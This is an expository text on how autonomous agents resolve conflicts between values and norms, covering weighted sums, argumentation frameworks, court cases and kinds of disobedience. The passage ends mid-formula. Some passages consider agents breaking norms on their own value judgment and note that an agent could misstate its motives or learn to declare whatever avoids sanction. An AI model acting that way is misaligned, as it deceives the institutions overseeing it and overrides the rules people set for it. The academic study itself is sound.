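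Incommensurable options need more care than ties. Suppose a clarinettist switches to a legal career slightly worse than the one she was first offered, then to a musical career slightly worse than the one she left. Each switch looks permissible if the musical and legal careers are incommensurable, yet she ends up worse off and might even pay to return to her original career. This can't happen with exact ties, because if the two original careers were equally good, the slightly worse legal career would be worse than her original musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Broome thinks people may change their minds as long as they disown the earlier choice, and finds it puzzling only if they endorse both choices at once. Chang thinks that committing to an option can create a new reason to stick with it. Software can similarly record how it broke a deadlock and treat the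 result as a priority until someone changes it.

### The weighted sum

For each action a, let vᵢ(a) be how well the action serves value i, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Let wᵢ be the weight of value i, with all the weights adding up to 1. The action's total score is

S(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₖvₖ(a)

and the agent must do whatever all the actions with the highest total have in common. Here are some invented scores for the doorway:

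| Action | Timeliness | Civility | Total with equal weights | Worse of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Briefly excuse itself | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

With equal weights the agent must excuse itself, even though this strictly violates both norms and every ranking in the five-step procedure rejects it. The result also depends on scoring compliance by degree, so that being one minute late scores better than being five minutes late, and a short interruption scores better than barging through. If the agent scored compliance as yes or no, excusing itself would get 0 on both values and lose to the other two actions at any weights.

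The weights don't have to be exactly equal. Let w be the weight on timeliness, so that 1 − w is the weight on civility. The totals are:

- Push through: w
- Wait: 1 − w
- Briefly excuse itself: 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.1w

The excuse is better than waiting when 0.7 − 0.1w > 1 − w, which simplifies to w > 1/3. It is better than pushing through when 0.7 − 0.1w > w, or w < 7/11 (about 0.64). The agent must therefore wait if w is below 1/3, excuse itself if w is between 1/3 and 7/11, and push through if w is above 7/11. At exactly 1/3 or 7/11, two actions tie, and the conflict and disjunctive readings apply again.

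The obligation stays the same whether timeliness counts for half as much as civility, one and three-quarter times as much, or anything in between. A designer may therefore be sure what the agent must do without being sure of the exact weights.

Whether a good compromise exists depends on the situation as well as the values. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, define conflict between two values relative to an action and a state of the world. Buying a flimsy $100 table instead of a sturdy $200 one serves frugality but harms quality. If the shop halves the price of the sturdy table, buying it serves both. Some pairs, such as a free market and a regulated economy, conflict inherently because every action that promotes one demotes the other. Even an inherent conflict may leave room for compromise, because the definitions track only whether an action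 raises or lowers a value, not by how much. A small tariff, for example, moves the economy less than a large one.

Chhogyal and colleagues also propose that two values which always rise and fall together are one value. This matters when weights are equal, because listing the same value twice gives it twice the weight of the others and tilts the result. Suppose a designer who means to be neutral gives "punctuality", "timeliness" and "civility" a weight of one third each. If punctuality and timeliness always receive the same scores, their combined weight is 2/3, which is above the 7/11 limit. The totals become about 0.67 for pushing through, 0.63 for the excuse and 0.33 for waiting, so the agent must push through.

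### A compromise that no weights select

Now suppose the two people are discussing something private, and even a short interruption is quite rude. The excuse's civility score drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and its total becomes 0.3 + 0.3w. The excuse beats pushing through only if w < 3/7 (about 0.43), and it beats waiting only if w > 7/13 (about 0.54). No weight satisfies both conditions, so the excuse is never the best action.

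Still, neither of the other actions is better than the excuse on both values, since pushing through is ruder and waiting is later. The weighted sum never selects the excuse because a mixture of the other two actions does better. An agent that pushed through 60 percent of the time and waited the other 40 percent would average 0.6 on timeliness, the same as the excuse, and 0.4 on civility, which is higher than the excuse scores. Under any weighted sum, a mixture is worth the average of its parts.

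This argument is more persuasive when the case comes up often. Over a hundred such mornings, a policy of sixty pushes and forty waits would achieve as much timeliness as a hundred excuses, and more civility. On a single morning, though, the agent either barges through a private conversation or arrives five minutes late, and someone who wanted to avoid both extremes could reasonably prefer the excuse.

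The maximin rule respects this preference by picking the action whose worst score is highest. With the lower civility score, the worst scores are 0 for pushing through, 0 for waiting and 0.3 for the excuse, so the agent must excuse itself.

Maximin ignores everything except the worst score. It would prefer an action scoring (0.31, 0.31) to one scoring (0.3, 1), even though the second is much more civil and only slightly less timely. It also doesn't help when compliance is yes-or-no. Every action in the doorway breaks at least one norm, so all three would have a worst score of 0.

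### What the scores have to mean

Even if each value is scored well, a weighted sum requires a unit of timeliness to be comparable with a unit of civility, so the meaning of "equal weights" depends on how the designer scaled each value.

In the table, 0 on timeliness means arriving five minutes late. Suppose another designer uses 0 for missing the meeting. On timeliness, waiting then scores 0.6, the excuse scores 0.84 and pushing through still scores 1. The situation is the same, and the gaps between the three scores are in the same proportions. But with equal weights and the original civility scores, the totals are now 0.5 for pushing through, 0.77 for the excuse and 0.8 for waiting, so the agent must wait.

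A weight therefore sets how much of one value makes up for a loss of the other, so it has no meaning until the designer fixes both scales. On the original scales, pushing through gets the full score for timeliness and none for civility, and waiting gets the reverse, so giving the values equal weights means judging the two actions equally good. A designer who finds it hard to say whether timeliness and civility "matter equally" might find it easier to say whether a five-minute delay is as bad as barging through the conversation.

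Maximin doesn't use weights, but it also depends on the scales, because it compares a level of timeliness directly with a level of civility. On the scale where missing the meeting is 0, the ruder excuse has a worst score of 0.3 and waiting has a worst score of 0.6, so maximin switches from the excuse to waiting. Of the three methods, only lexicographic choice avoids this problem. It compares timeliness with timeliness and civility with civility, so the designer can stretch either scale without affecting the result.

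### When weights reproduce a ranking

Weights can sometimes reproduce a ranking exactly. Suppose there are three ranked values, each with one norm that the agent either complies with or does not, and the norms have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Complying with only the top norm scores 4, while complying with only the other two scores 3. The middle norm also outweighs the lowest, by 2 to 1. The eight possible patterns of compliance therefore score from 0 to 7, in the same order that lexicographic choice puts them. Dividing the weights by 7 makes them add up to 1 and preserves this order.

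In general, this works if each weight is greater than the sum of all the weights below it. It stops working in several common situations:

- **Several norms for one value.** If the middle value has two norms and each has a weight of 2, complying with both of them and with the lowest norm scores 5, which beats the top norm's 4.
- **Graded scores.** An action scoring (0.6, 0, 0) should win under a ranking, because it is best on the top value. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 it gets 2.4, and an action scoring (0.5, 1, 1) gets 5.
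- **Cases nobody foresaw.** Larger weights can repair either problem if the designer knows how fine the scores are. If they come in steps of 0.1, weights of 121, 11 and 1 are enough, because a single step on the top value is worth 12.1 and the other two values together are worth at most 12. If differences on the top value can be arbitrarily small, no fixed weights will do.

For a finite list of actions with known scores, some set of weights always gives the same result as ranking the values. In the doorway, any timeliness weight above 7/11 makes the agent push through, as does ranking timeliness first. But a designer must choose the weights before knowing every doorway, and in another one, waiting a second might gain so much civility that the weighted agent would wait.

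Under a strict ranking, any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping". He also described a milder relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls discontinuity. In one form, once there is enough of value B, any amount of value A outranks any further amount of B. That could suit an assistant whose users stop caring about timeliness once the assistant is within a minute of the start. It would trade timeliness against civility up to that point and then choose the more civil option.

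Converting a ranking into weights requires information that the ranking doesn't contain. A ranking of three values fits weights of 4, 2 and 1 as well as weights of 4, 3 and 2, but the two lower values together outweigh the top one only in the second case. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) converts a linear order of values into numbers so that software can compare whole sets of norms. Each norm supports values to a degree of at least 1, so adding a norm to a set always raises the set's score.

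Allegri (2022), in *Conflicting Values and Moral Pluralism in Normative Ethics*, argues against fixed hierarchies of principles. If the highest principle calls for one action and two middle principles call for another, the ordering does not determine whether the two together should prevail. Lexicographic choice always sides with the highest principle, but that is an extra assumption about how to use the ordering. With weights, the designer has to decide the matter openly. Some systems attach the weights to norms rather than values, as *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) does by assigning a cost to violating each norm.

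### Obligation as the highest-valued action

Some logics define obligatory actions as those that maximise value. Deontic Action Model Logic, which Cignarale applied to the miners case, gives each possible world a natural number for how desirable it is. It treats the worlds the agent considers possible as equally likely, so an action's expected value is a plain average. An action that ties for the highest average is still obligatory.

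A designer could apply this logic to the doorway by multiplying the equal-weight totals by 20, which gives 10 for pushing through, 10 for waiting and 13 for the excuse. The agent ought then to excuse itself. If the excuse is unavailable, both remaining actions are obligatory, so the logic follows the conflict reading. Cignarale regards multiple, often conflicting, obligations as an expected feature of deontic logics and leaves their resolution to other work. Two tied obligations don't create an obligation to do both, because the logic attaches each obligation to a particular action and combines only requirements that belong to the same action.

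Horty's utilitarian version of stit logic gives the disjunctive answer. "Stit" stands for "sees to it that", and the logic describes an action by the set of futures it leaves open. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) uses it to analyse Intel's proposed driving rules for autonomous vehicles. Each future has a numerical value. One action dominates another if it is preferable whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The agent ought to bring something about only if every optimal action guarantees it.

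When pushing through and waiting are tied, both are optimal. Each guarantees that the agent is on time or does not interrupt, so the agent ought to see to it that at least one of these holds, but nothing more specific. In one of the models that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present, two optimal actions have no guaranteed result in common, so the agent has no obligation at all.

The two logics also differ where there is no tie. Suppose the miners' location is treated as outside the rescuers' control, like another driver's choice. No option does better than another in both locations, so all three are optimal in the stit logic, and the rescuers may block a shaft at random. Cignarale's logic avoids this unpopular verdict, but only by relying on the two locations being equally likely. The stit logic doesn't need probabilities.

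Neither logic includes a method for weighing timeliness against civility. Each requires a single number for every outcome, shared by all the agents, so someone has to choose the scales and weights before the logic can be used.

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* ranks values by importance and weights those on the same level equally. At each level, an outcome's score is the number of values it satisfies minus the number it violates. For Anna, the robot whose five tasks share a single level, completing three tasks scores 1 and completing two scores −1, so all ten ways to complete exactly two tasks tie. If timeliness and civility shared a level and the agent scored each as either satisfied or violated, pushing through and waiting would each score 0, and the excuse would score −2. Equal weights favour compromise only when the agent scores values by degree.

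The same work considers who is responsible when a choice between equally good plans turns out badly. Suppose the robot has two plans, and a customer can get in the way. One plan completes two tasks if the customer goes left and none if the customer goes right, and the other plan does the reverse. Either plan may leave both tasks undone when the other would have completed them. On a simple definition, the robot is then responsible for both failures. Under a refined definition, the robot is excused if the customer could have acted in a way that made the robot's plan the better one, which is always the case here.

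A plan minimises responsibility in the simple sense exactly when it minimises the worst possible regret, where regret is the gap between what happened and what another plan would have achieved. A plan minimises responsibility without an excuse exactly when no other plan dominates it.

Minimising regret is also a sensible rule for an agent that doesn't know the weights. In the doorway example with the ruder excuse, the excuse falls 0.7 short of the best action if only civility matters and 0.4 short if only timeliness matters, so its worst regret is 0.7. Pushing through and waiting each have a worst regret of 1. The agent should therefore excuse itself, even though the excuse isn't the best action under any weights.

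### Is there a common scale?

A weighted sum presupposes that all values fit on one scale, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. The best argument that they do is that people routinely compare things that have little in common. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It seems wrong to call either more creative, or to call them exactly equal. But consider a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and it would be odd if one small step up the series made comparison impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo seem comparable too.

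This supports comparing values more than it supports assigning them numerical weights. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal. Two actions on a par can't be represented by equal totals, because a small improvement to one would then always make it better than the other, and parity doesn't require that.

The theory of rational choice also gives some reason to use a common scale. If a choice is justified only when the option is at least as good as every alternative, nobody can justify choosing between incommensurable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that an option be no worse than the others. An agent that follows Sen's standard can act without a common scale, but it may drift from one option to another, as the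 clarinettist did.

Raz argues that the nature of some values rules out a common scale. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thinks that part of being a spouse is refusing to treat companionship and money as commensurable. He doesn't rank companionship strictly above money either, because he thinks people who take the money are not acting against reason. In his view, they have chosen a way of life that excludes a certain kind of relationship. Raz therefore thinks it is a mistake to set a price on the month, as a weighted sum would, or to treat it as worth more than any amount of money, as a strict ranking would. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. That may be less of a problem for a designer, whose agent has to fit in with the conventions of the people it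 serves.

People often feel a loss after making a hard choice, and Griffin explains this without assuming that the values were incommensurable. Someone who prefers vanilla and takes two scoops of it may still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla does not replace it. Similarly, an agent that pushes through may owe an apology even if its designers were quite certain that timeliness mattered more.

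Allegri raises a different objection, to utilitarianism. Suppose two actions produce the same benefits and harms, but one keeps an agreement and the other breaks it. Utilitarianism ranks them equally, yet most people would say that the agent should keep the agreement, even if breaking it did slightly more good. This shows that benefits and harms are not all that counts. The objection doesn't rule out a weighted sum, because a designer can add keeping agreements as another value with its own weight.

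Adding the weights of values may not be enough if reasons aren't additive. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, contrasts cases where an agent ought to act if at least one of two factors is present with cases where it ought to act only if both are. Keeling argues that an additive model can accommodate either kind of case but not both, and that allowing imprecise weights doesn't help. Roughly, for either factor to be enough, each weight must exceed the weight of the reasons against acting, and for both to be necessary, neither weight may exceed it while their sum does. A designer who meets both patterns has to make the weights depend on the context, so they no longer give a stable account of what matters.

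Allegri thinks some indeterminacy in moral theory is unavoidable, and welcome because it leaves room for judgement. A program can allow for this by using a range of weights instead of a single set. Suppose its users are confident only that the weight on timeliness lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With the original scores, the excuse is best at every weight in that range, so the agent must excuse itself. If the range extends down to 0.3, waiting is best at the low end. The agent then must not push through, but it may either wait or excuse itself, and it can ask the users which they would prefer.

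## When do an agent's values justify breaking a norm?

The agent in the doorway has to break a norm whatever it does, and its values only determine which one. An agent may also have good reason to break a norm that it could easily follow. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) give the example of a park that keeps vehicles out with bollards. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance and so reduce the visitor safety that the rule exists to protect. Because no designer can foresee every case like this, Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that an agent should be able to reason about the values its norms serve. It can then work out when to break a norm and, since there are often several ways to break one, how.

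### Arguing for an action

Their method starts with arguments of a fixed form: in these circumstances, do this action, to reach this state, which promotes this value. For example, the meeting is about to start and two people are blocking the doorway, so the agent should push through, in order to arrive on time, which promotes timeliness. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, treat such an argument as a presumption, which stands unless somebody raises a critical question that it cannot answer. In the doorway the questions include:

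- **Are the circumstances as described?** The organiser may have postponed the meeting.
- **Will the action lead to that state?** The two people may refuse to move.
- **Does reaching the state promote the value?** Arriving on time achieves little if the agent has brought the wrong document.
- **Is there another way to promote the same value?** The room may have a second door.
- **Would another action promote a more important value?** Waiting would promote civility.

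The last two correspond to attacks described in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003). Only the last depends on the value ordering.

Bench-Capon and Modgil list twelve kinds of reason for or against an action. Some concern effects beyond the next state. An agent may have reason to do something that only makes it possible to promote a value later, or to avoid something that puts a value at risk later. An action can also promote or demote a value in itself. For example, barging through a conversation is rude whatever the consequences.

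The agent generates its arguments from a model called an action-based alternating transition system with values. The model contains states, such as "doorway blocked, meeting about to start", and joint actions, each combining one action from every agent. A function τ gives the state τ(q, j) that results from joint action j in state q. Another function, δ, labels each transition between states with +, − or = for each value, depending on whether the transition promotes, demotes or does not affect that value.

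Pushing through while the two people stay put is marked + for timeliness and − for civility. Waiting is marked − for timeliness if they keep talking, but gets no − if they step aside at once. The agent controls only its own part of the joint action, so it has to form a belief about what the others will do before it compares its arguments.

### When one argument defeats another

The arguments for pushing through and for not interrupting attack each other. In a standard argumentation framework every attack succeeds, so the two arguments are evenly matched. Bench-Capon makes success depend on an audience, a term from the legal philosopher Perelman, who held that an argument's force depends on whom it addresses. Each audience has its own value ordering, and an attack that succeeds is a defeat:

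*a* defeats *b* for an audience if *a* attacks *b* and the audience does not rank *b*'s value above *a*'s.

If an audience ranks timeliness above civility, the argument for pushing through defeats the argument for civility, and the attack in the other direction fails. If it ranks civility higher, the reverse holds. If the values are tied or unranked, both attacks succeed and the audience has two defensible positions, as in Horty's default logic without priorities.

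A complete ranking of values without ties usually leaves one defensible position. Arguments can attack one another in a circle, but if the circle involves more than one value, some argument in it attacks one that serves a more important value. That attack fails, which breaks the circle. Software can then accept every argument that nothing defeats, discard whatever those arguments defeat, and repeat until no arguments remain. The method can fail only if all the arguments in a circle serve the same value.

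The acceptability of some arguments does not depend on how an audience ranks its values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, call an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if some audience does, and indefensible if none does. To prevent wishful thinking, they assign factual arguments to the value of truth, which every audience must rank first. If the organiser has postponed the meeting, the argument for pushing through is indefensible, however much the agent values timeliness.

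### Passing a parked car

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to the British rule that drivers keep to the left. The rule prevents collisions, so it serves both progress and safety. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the driver's lane, another car is coming the other way, and both cars can stop safely. Each car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The driver obeys the rule in 15 of them and breaks it in 10. These are the most important outcomes:

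| Driver's action | Rule | If the oncoming car keeps going | If the oncoming car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Obeys | Hits the obstacle, demoting own progress and safety | The same |
| Stop | Obeys | Demotes own progress | The same |
| Change lane | Breaks | Head-on collision, demoting both drivers' progress and safety | Demotes the other driver's progress |
| Mount the pavement | Breaks | Endangers pedestrians | The same |

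Every way of obeying the rule demotes at least one of the values it serves. A driver who ranks safety above progress still stops, because changing lanes risks a head-on collision, while one who ranks progress higher changes lanes and hopes the other car will stop.

The ordering alone does not support this second choice, since a collision would delay the driver too. The driver must also expect the other car to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest either supporting that belief with further arguments, such as that the other driver is unlikely to be as reckless, or calculating an expected value. Even if the other car is certain to stop, the driver gets past by delaying the other driver, so the ordering must also rank the driver's own progress above the other's.

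If nothing is coming, changing lane harms neither progress nor safety, while stopping harms progress, so the driver should break the rule whichever value ranks higher. The same values determine how to break it. Mounting the pavement would also get the car past the obstacle, but it could injure a pedestrian, so changing lane is better even if there are probably no pedestrians nearby.

The choice between these violations is easy because they affect different values. In the doorway, however, barging through in silence and pushing through with an apology both demote civility, and a − label does not show how large the loss is. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention degrees of promotion as a possible extension that needs more work. Until a designer adds something like this, the agent can use the method to decide to interrupt, but not to choose the polite way of doing it.

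### Arguing about whole plans

Passing a parked car takes one decision, but most errands take several. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, apply value-based argument to complete plans. In their example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user. It ranks safety first, then keeping itself in good condition, then the neighbour's privacy. It has three plans:

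| Plan | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the neighbour's garden | Nothing | Privacy |
| Take the normal path and cross the road away from the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| Take the normal path, use the crosswalk and step through water | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

Modal logic provides a way to check whether the plans work. The formula □α p means that p is true after action α. If p is "the robot is at the pharmacy", then □α₂□α₄□α₅ p means that performing α₂, α₄ and α₅ in that order gets the robot there. Software can check whether this formula holds in a transition system, and whether any step of the plan promotes or demotes a given value.

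Each result then becomes an argument. An ordinary argument supports a plan because it promotes a value, and a blocking argument opposes a plan because it demotes one. Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan. An attack fails if the attacking argument's value is less important than that of the argument it attacks. The argument that the third plan promotes safety defeats the blocking argument about the water, and no argument defeats the safety argument, so the robot uses the crosswalk and gets wet.

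The robot acts differently under other value orderings. If it ranks good condition first, then privacy, then safety, it crosses away from the crosswalk. If it keeps good condition first but ranks safety above privacy, a blocking argument defeats every argument for a plan, so the robot has no acceptable plan.

Luo and colleagues designed the framework so that the robot would not have to turn its ranking of values into a ranking of plans. As a result, the robot can overlook a clear improvement. Suppose there were also a dry route with a crosswalk. The argument that the wet route promotes safety and the same argument for the dry route would defeat each other, and each plan would belong to a defensible position, so both would count as optimal. The lexicographic procedure would compare the routes on the next value and choose the dry one. The robot could also never choose a plan that promotes no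 value, even if it harmed nothing, because the plan would have no argument in its favour.

The framework represents values and plans but not norms. Norms commonly forbid trespass and careless crossing, so the framework's decisions often amount to obeying or breaking a norm. However, the robot would not detect that it had broken a norm, and could not explain why it had done so.

### Which orderings are acceptable?

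If an agent may rank its values in any order, it can defend almost any violation by picking a convenient ranking. For example, a driver who wants to overtake can always claim to value progress most.

Value-based argumentation rules out some of these defences. An agent cannot rely on false facts, because every audience ranks truth first. A designer can also fix the value ordering in advance, so that an agent that puts progress first at the parked car must do the same at the next junction. An inspector can test how much a defence depends on the ordering. The five values in the traffic example (progress and safety for each driver, and safety for pedestrians) can be ranked in only 120 ways without ties. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding whether any ordering would make an argument acceptable is NP-complete, so the check may become impractical with many values, but evaluating the arguments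 under a given ordering remains easy.

These checks do not show that an ordering is good. To judge that, Bench-Capon and Modgil look to the ordering that prevails in the society where the agent will act. They suggest finding it in case law and in stories with a moral. Case law is useful because judges often decide hard cases by preferring one value to another. A program called AGATHA, for example, searched for the value ordering that best explained a set of decisions. In stories with a moral, the values are clear and the author signals which choice was right. Bench-Capon and Modgil do not propose learning orderings from large datasets, because such methods are good at finding rules, but the cases that matter here are exceptions, which a single precedent may settle.

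Stories do not all teach the same ordering of values. In Aesop's fable, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the ant refuses to share its food. One can defend the refusal by ranking justice above the grasshopper's life. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, the father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance, which suggests ranking mercy above justice. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that morality may supply only a partial ordering, and think some diversity among agents may be welcome.

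They still do not accept every ordering of values. If the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper for singing and the harvest then fails, it is defensible for the ant either to keep its promise and starve or to break it and live. But if the ant has food to spare, no acceptable ordering permits it to refuse payment. They also cite an earlier proposal that a moral agent does not put a lesser value of its own above a more important value of someone else's. Under this proposal, a driver who risks another person's life to save a minute acts immorally, although this judgment assumes that safety matters more than progress.

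The appeal to society is the weakest part of this account, because the prevailing ordering of values may be unjust. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe a feudal society that ranks deference above justice. An agent that learned its values from that society's courts and stories would presumably learn the same ranking, and so would count as acceptable there. People within a society also disagree about priorities, and its courts and stories don't reflect everyone's.

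An agent can also keep an acceptable value ordering but misdescribe which value its action promotes. For example, an agent that may not rank timeliness above civility might claim that its interruption promotes safety. The right response is to ask the critical question of whether the action really promotes the claimed value, but this check works only if someone raises it.

### What courts accept

Courts have long experience of deciding when someone was entitled to break a rule. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, use court decisions to work out when an agent may break a norm. They set sanctions aside because they think the sanction should depend on whether the violation was legitimate, not the other way round.

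Their framework adapts the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of the claims that people make when they communicate in public. Suppose an autonomous vehicle drives on the wrong side of the road and explains that it was avoiding a collision. Its explanation makes three claims:

- **Objective validity:** A collision really was imminent.
- **Subjective validity:** The vehicle believed that a collision was imminent, even if it was mistaken.
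- **Practical validity:** Swerving was sensible in the context. It would not have been if the vehicle risked several head-on collisions to avoid a minor bump.

A defensible violation should pass all three tests, though legal cases usually depend on one of them. In Ploof v. Putnam, a man tied his boat to someone else's dock during a storm to protect his family, and the dock owner's employee untied it. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified what would otherwise have been trespass. Singh and Singh classify the case under objective validity, because the evidence established that there was a storm.

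Two other cases were decided on practical validity. In Re A, an English court allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins against their parents' wishes, because the operation could save one twin and both would die without it. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. Therapists must normally keep what patients tell them confidential, but the court held that the woman's parents could bring a claim because nobody had warned her or them. Tarasoff suggests that an agent may sometimes be obliged, and not only permitted, to break a norm.

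Singh and Singh conclude from Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad that an agent has no obligation to break a norm if it could not predict the harm that following the norm would cause. In that case, railway workers helped a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a package of fireworks. The explosion knocked over a scale, which injured a woman on the platform. The court found that the workers could not have foreseen her injury.

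They recognise several reasons for breaking a norm: to protect the interests of the person the agent serves (the client), to promote the client's values, to serve the public interest, or to protest against the norm itself. They turn the first reason into an argument scheme. An agent ought to protect its client's interests, and breaking norm N is one way to do so, therefore the agent should break N, provided that the three validity claims hold. For example, a volunteer who overstates a poor client's income on a loan application may leave the client with unaffordable payments. But they think all three claims may hold if the volunteer does it to offset the bank's bias against minorities.

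The cases make this account less speculative than one based on invented examples, but several combinations of reason and validity claim have no clear case. The example for the public interest and objective validity is a ban on smoking on aircraft, which is a new norm rather than a breach of one. The cases are also about people and come from American, Canadian and English courts. Singh and Singh acknowledge that cultures giving less weight to individual interests may judge some violations differently.

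### Four kinds of disobedience

An institution that monitors agents has to decide how to respond to a breach, and the same act can call for different responses. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as intentional norm violation and distinguish four types:

| Type | Example | What the agent wants | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
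| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | To avoid notice and punishment | Sanction, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | To have the fine waived | Record the breach and waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts to protest a rule that also blocks health information | To change the rule | Sanction, and log the protest as a reason to review the rule |
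| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich | To be seen and punished | Sanction, and exclude the case from any review of the rule |

The types of violation differ partly in the defence the agent can offer. A justification gives a reason for the institution not to punish the agent. An explanation clarifies why the agent acted as it did, and an activist's explanation is that the rule ought to change. An excuse shows that the agent could not help breaking the norm, so it applies to unintentional violations.

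Slavkovik and colleagues propose a three-step procedure in which the institution checks whether a norm applied and whether the agent broke it, classifies the breach, and selects the matching response. An agent that claims a justification must support it with evidence. Any breach that fits no other type counts as a direct violation. Because the procedure keeps norms separate from enforcement policy, an institution can waive a sanction without changing the norm or erasing the breach from the record.

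Slavkovik and colleagues derived the scheme's four types from six examples and earlier literature, and ran no experiments. They argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would not have revealed more weaknesses than their analysis did. That may be true of the definitions, but the analysis doesn't show how reliably an institution could apply them. The difference between a protester and a troll depends largely on what the agent declares about its motives, and an agent could learn to declare whatever gets the better response.

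They also use the philosopher Chris Tucker's theory of reasons to describe how an agent could decide whether to disobey. Each reason for choosing one option over another has two weights. Its justifying weight measures how far it makes the option acceptable, and its requiring weight measures how far it counts against the alternative. An option is acceptable if its justifying weight at least equals the alternative's requiring weight, and it is required if its requiring weight exceeds the alternative's justifying weight. Because the two weights are separate, an agent can have enough reason to break a norm without being required to break it.

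In their example, an activist compares open protest with obedience. Protest is acceptable because its justifying weight (8) is at least the requiring weight of obedience (3). It is also required because its requiring weight (5) is greater than the justifying weight of obedience (4). If the requiring weight of protest fell by just 1, the activist would be free to protest but would not have to.

Slavkovik and colleagues treat the taxi's speeding as unjustifiable, which conflicts with Bench-Capon and Modgil's approach. The road is dry and empty and visibility is good, so speeding seems to promote progress without harming safety, just as changing lane to pass a parked car does when nothing is coming. A simple comparison of those two values would favour speeding. However, a driver who refuses to pass the parked car may be stuck, whereas the taxi loses only a few minutes by driving at 50 km/h,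 and the +, − and = labels do not capture that difference. People also benefit from being able to rely on a speed limit, which neither progress nor safety fully reflects. A designer who wants the taxi to slow down would have to add reliability as a value or measure how much progress is at stake.

### Does the agent in the doorway have a justification?

Suppose the agent pushes through because it ranks timeliness above civility, and the two people complain. According to Singh and Singh, its value ordering is only part of its defence. The agent must also show that the meeting was about to start, that there was no other way in, and that it believed both at the time. Finally, it must show that interrupting was reasonable in the context, which depends on the consequences of a five-minute delay.

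Personal values are a recognised reason for breaking a norm, but they still need practical validity. The agent easily meets this requirement if the document was an evacuation order, but probably fails if it was last month's minutes, even if its user sincerely cares more about punctuality than manners.

Slavkovik and colleagues set a different test. A justification has to show that obeying the norm was not feasible within the existing system of norms. The agent could easily have obeyed norm C by waiting, so it can argue only that it could not obey both C and T. Whether that is enough depends on who has adopted the priority for timeliness:

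| Where timeliness ranks above civility | What the agent has | Response |
|---|---|---|
| In the system's own rules for resolving conflicts | No breach to answer for | None |
| In the institution's enforcement policy | A justification | Record the breach and waive the sanction |
| Only in the agent's own value system | An explanation | Sanction |

The first row follows because the procedure resolves conflicts between norms before determining which obligations apply. If T prevails at that stage, the agent has no obligation under C, so no breach is recorded. This is the drowning problem again. An institution that wants the two people to get an apology should instead put the priority in its enforcement policy.

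In the third row, the agent has an explanation but no justification, however consistent its values are. It could try to use the conflict as an excuse, since Slavkovik and colleagues cite earlier work in which priorities among conflicting norms can excuse a breach. But their procedure treats excused breaches as unintentional, and the agent interrupted on purpose.

If the agent's users think C should make an exception for meetings that are about to start, a more honest option is for the agent to interrupt openly, explain why the norm should change and accept the sanction. The institution would then classify the interruption as civil disobedience and log it as a reason to review the norm.

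## How can norms be chosen in advance to fit a value system?

Before another agent reaches the doorway, an institution that reviews norm C can drop it, add an exception, or look for a new set of norms that serves both timeliness and civility reasonably well. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, give a practical reason for changing the norms rather than the agents. Building values into an agent's reasoning requires access to its inner workings, and a platform's host often did not develop the agents that use it.

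### Measuring how well a norm fits a value

A norm's alignment with a value is the change in preference, judged by that value, over the states that the norm leads to. This definition treats values as standards for judging outcomes. Sierra et al. (2021) state this assumption explicitly, saying that a value lets one compare two states of the world and so decide which of two actions is better.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) builds on this work and turns the definition into a formula. It describes the world as a set of states with transitions between them, and a norm changes which transitions can happen. For example, an untaxed salary S takes a worker's money from M to M + S. A 20 percent income tax replaces this transition with one from M to M + 0.8S. A path is a series of transitions, each starting where the last one ended.

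Let R(s, s′) be a number from −1 to 1 for how much better state s′ is than state s, according to one value and one agent. The alignment of norm n is

D(n) = (1/|P|) Σₚ (1/|p|) Σ R(s, s′)

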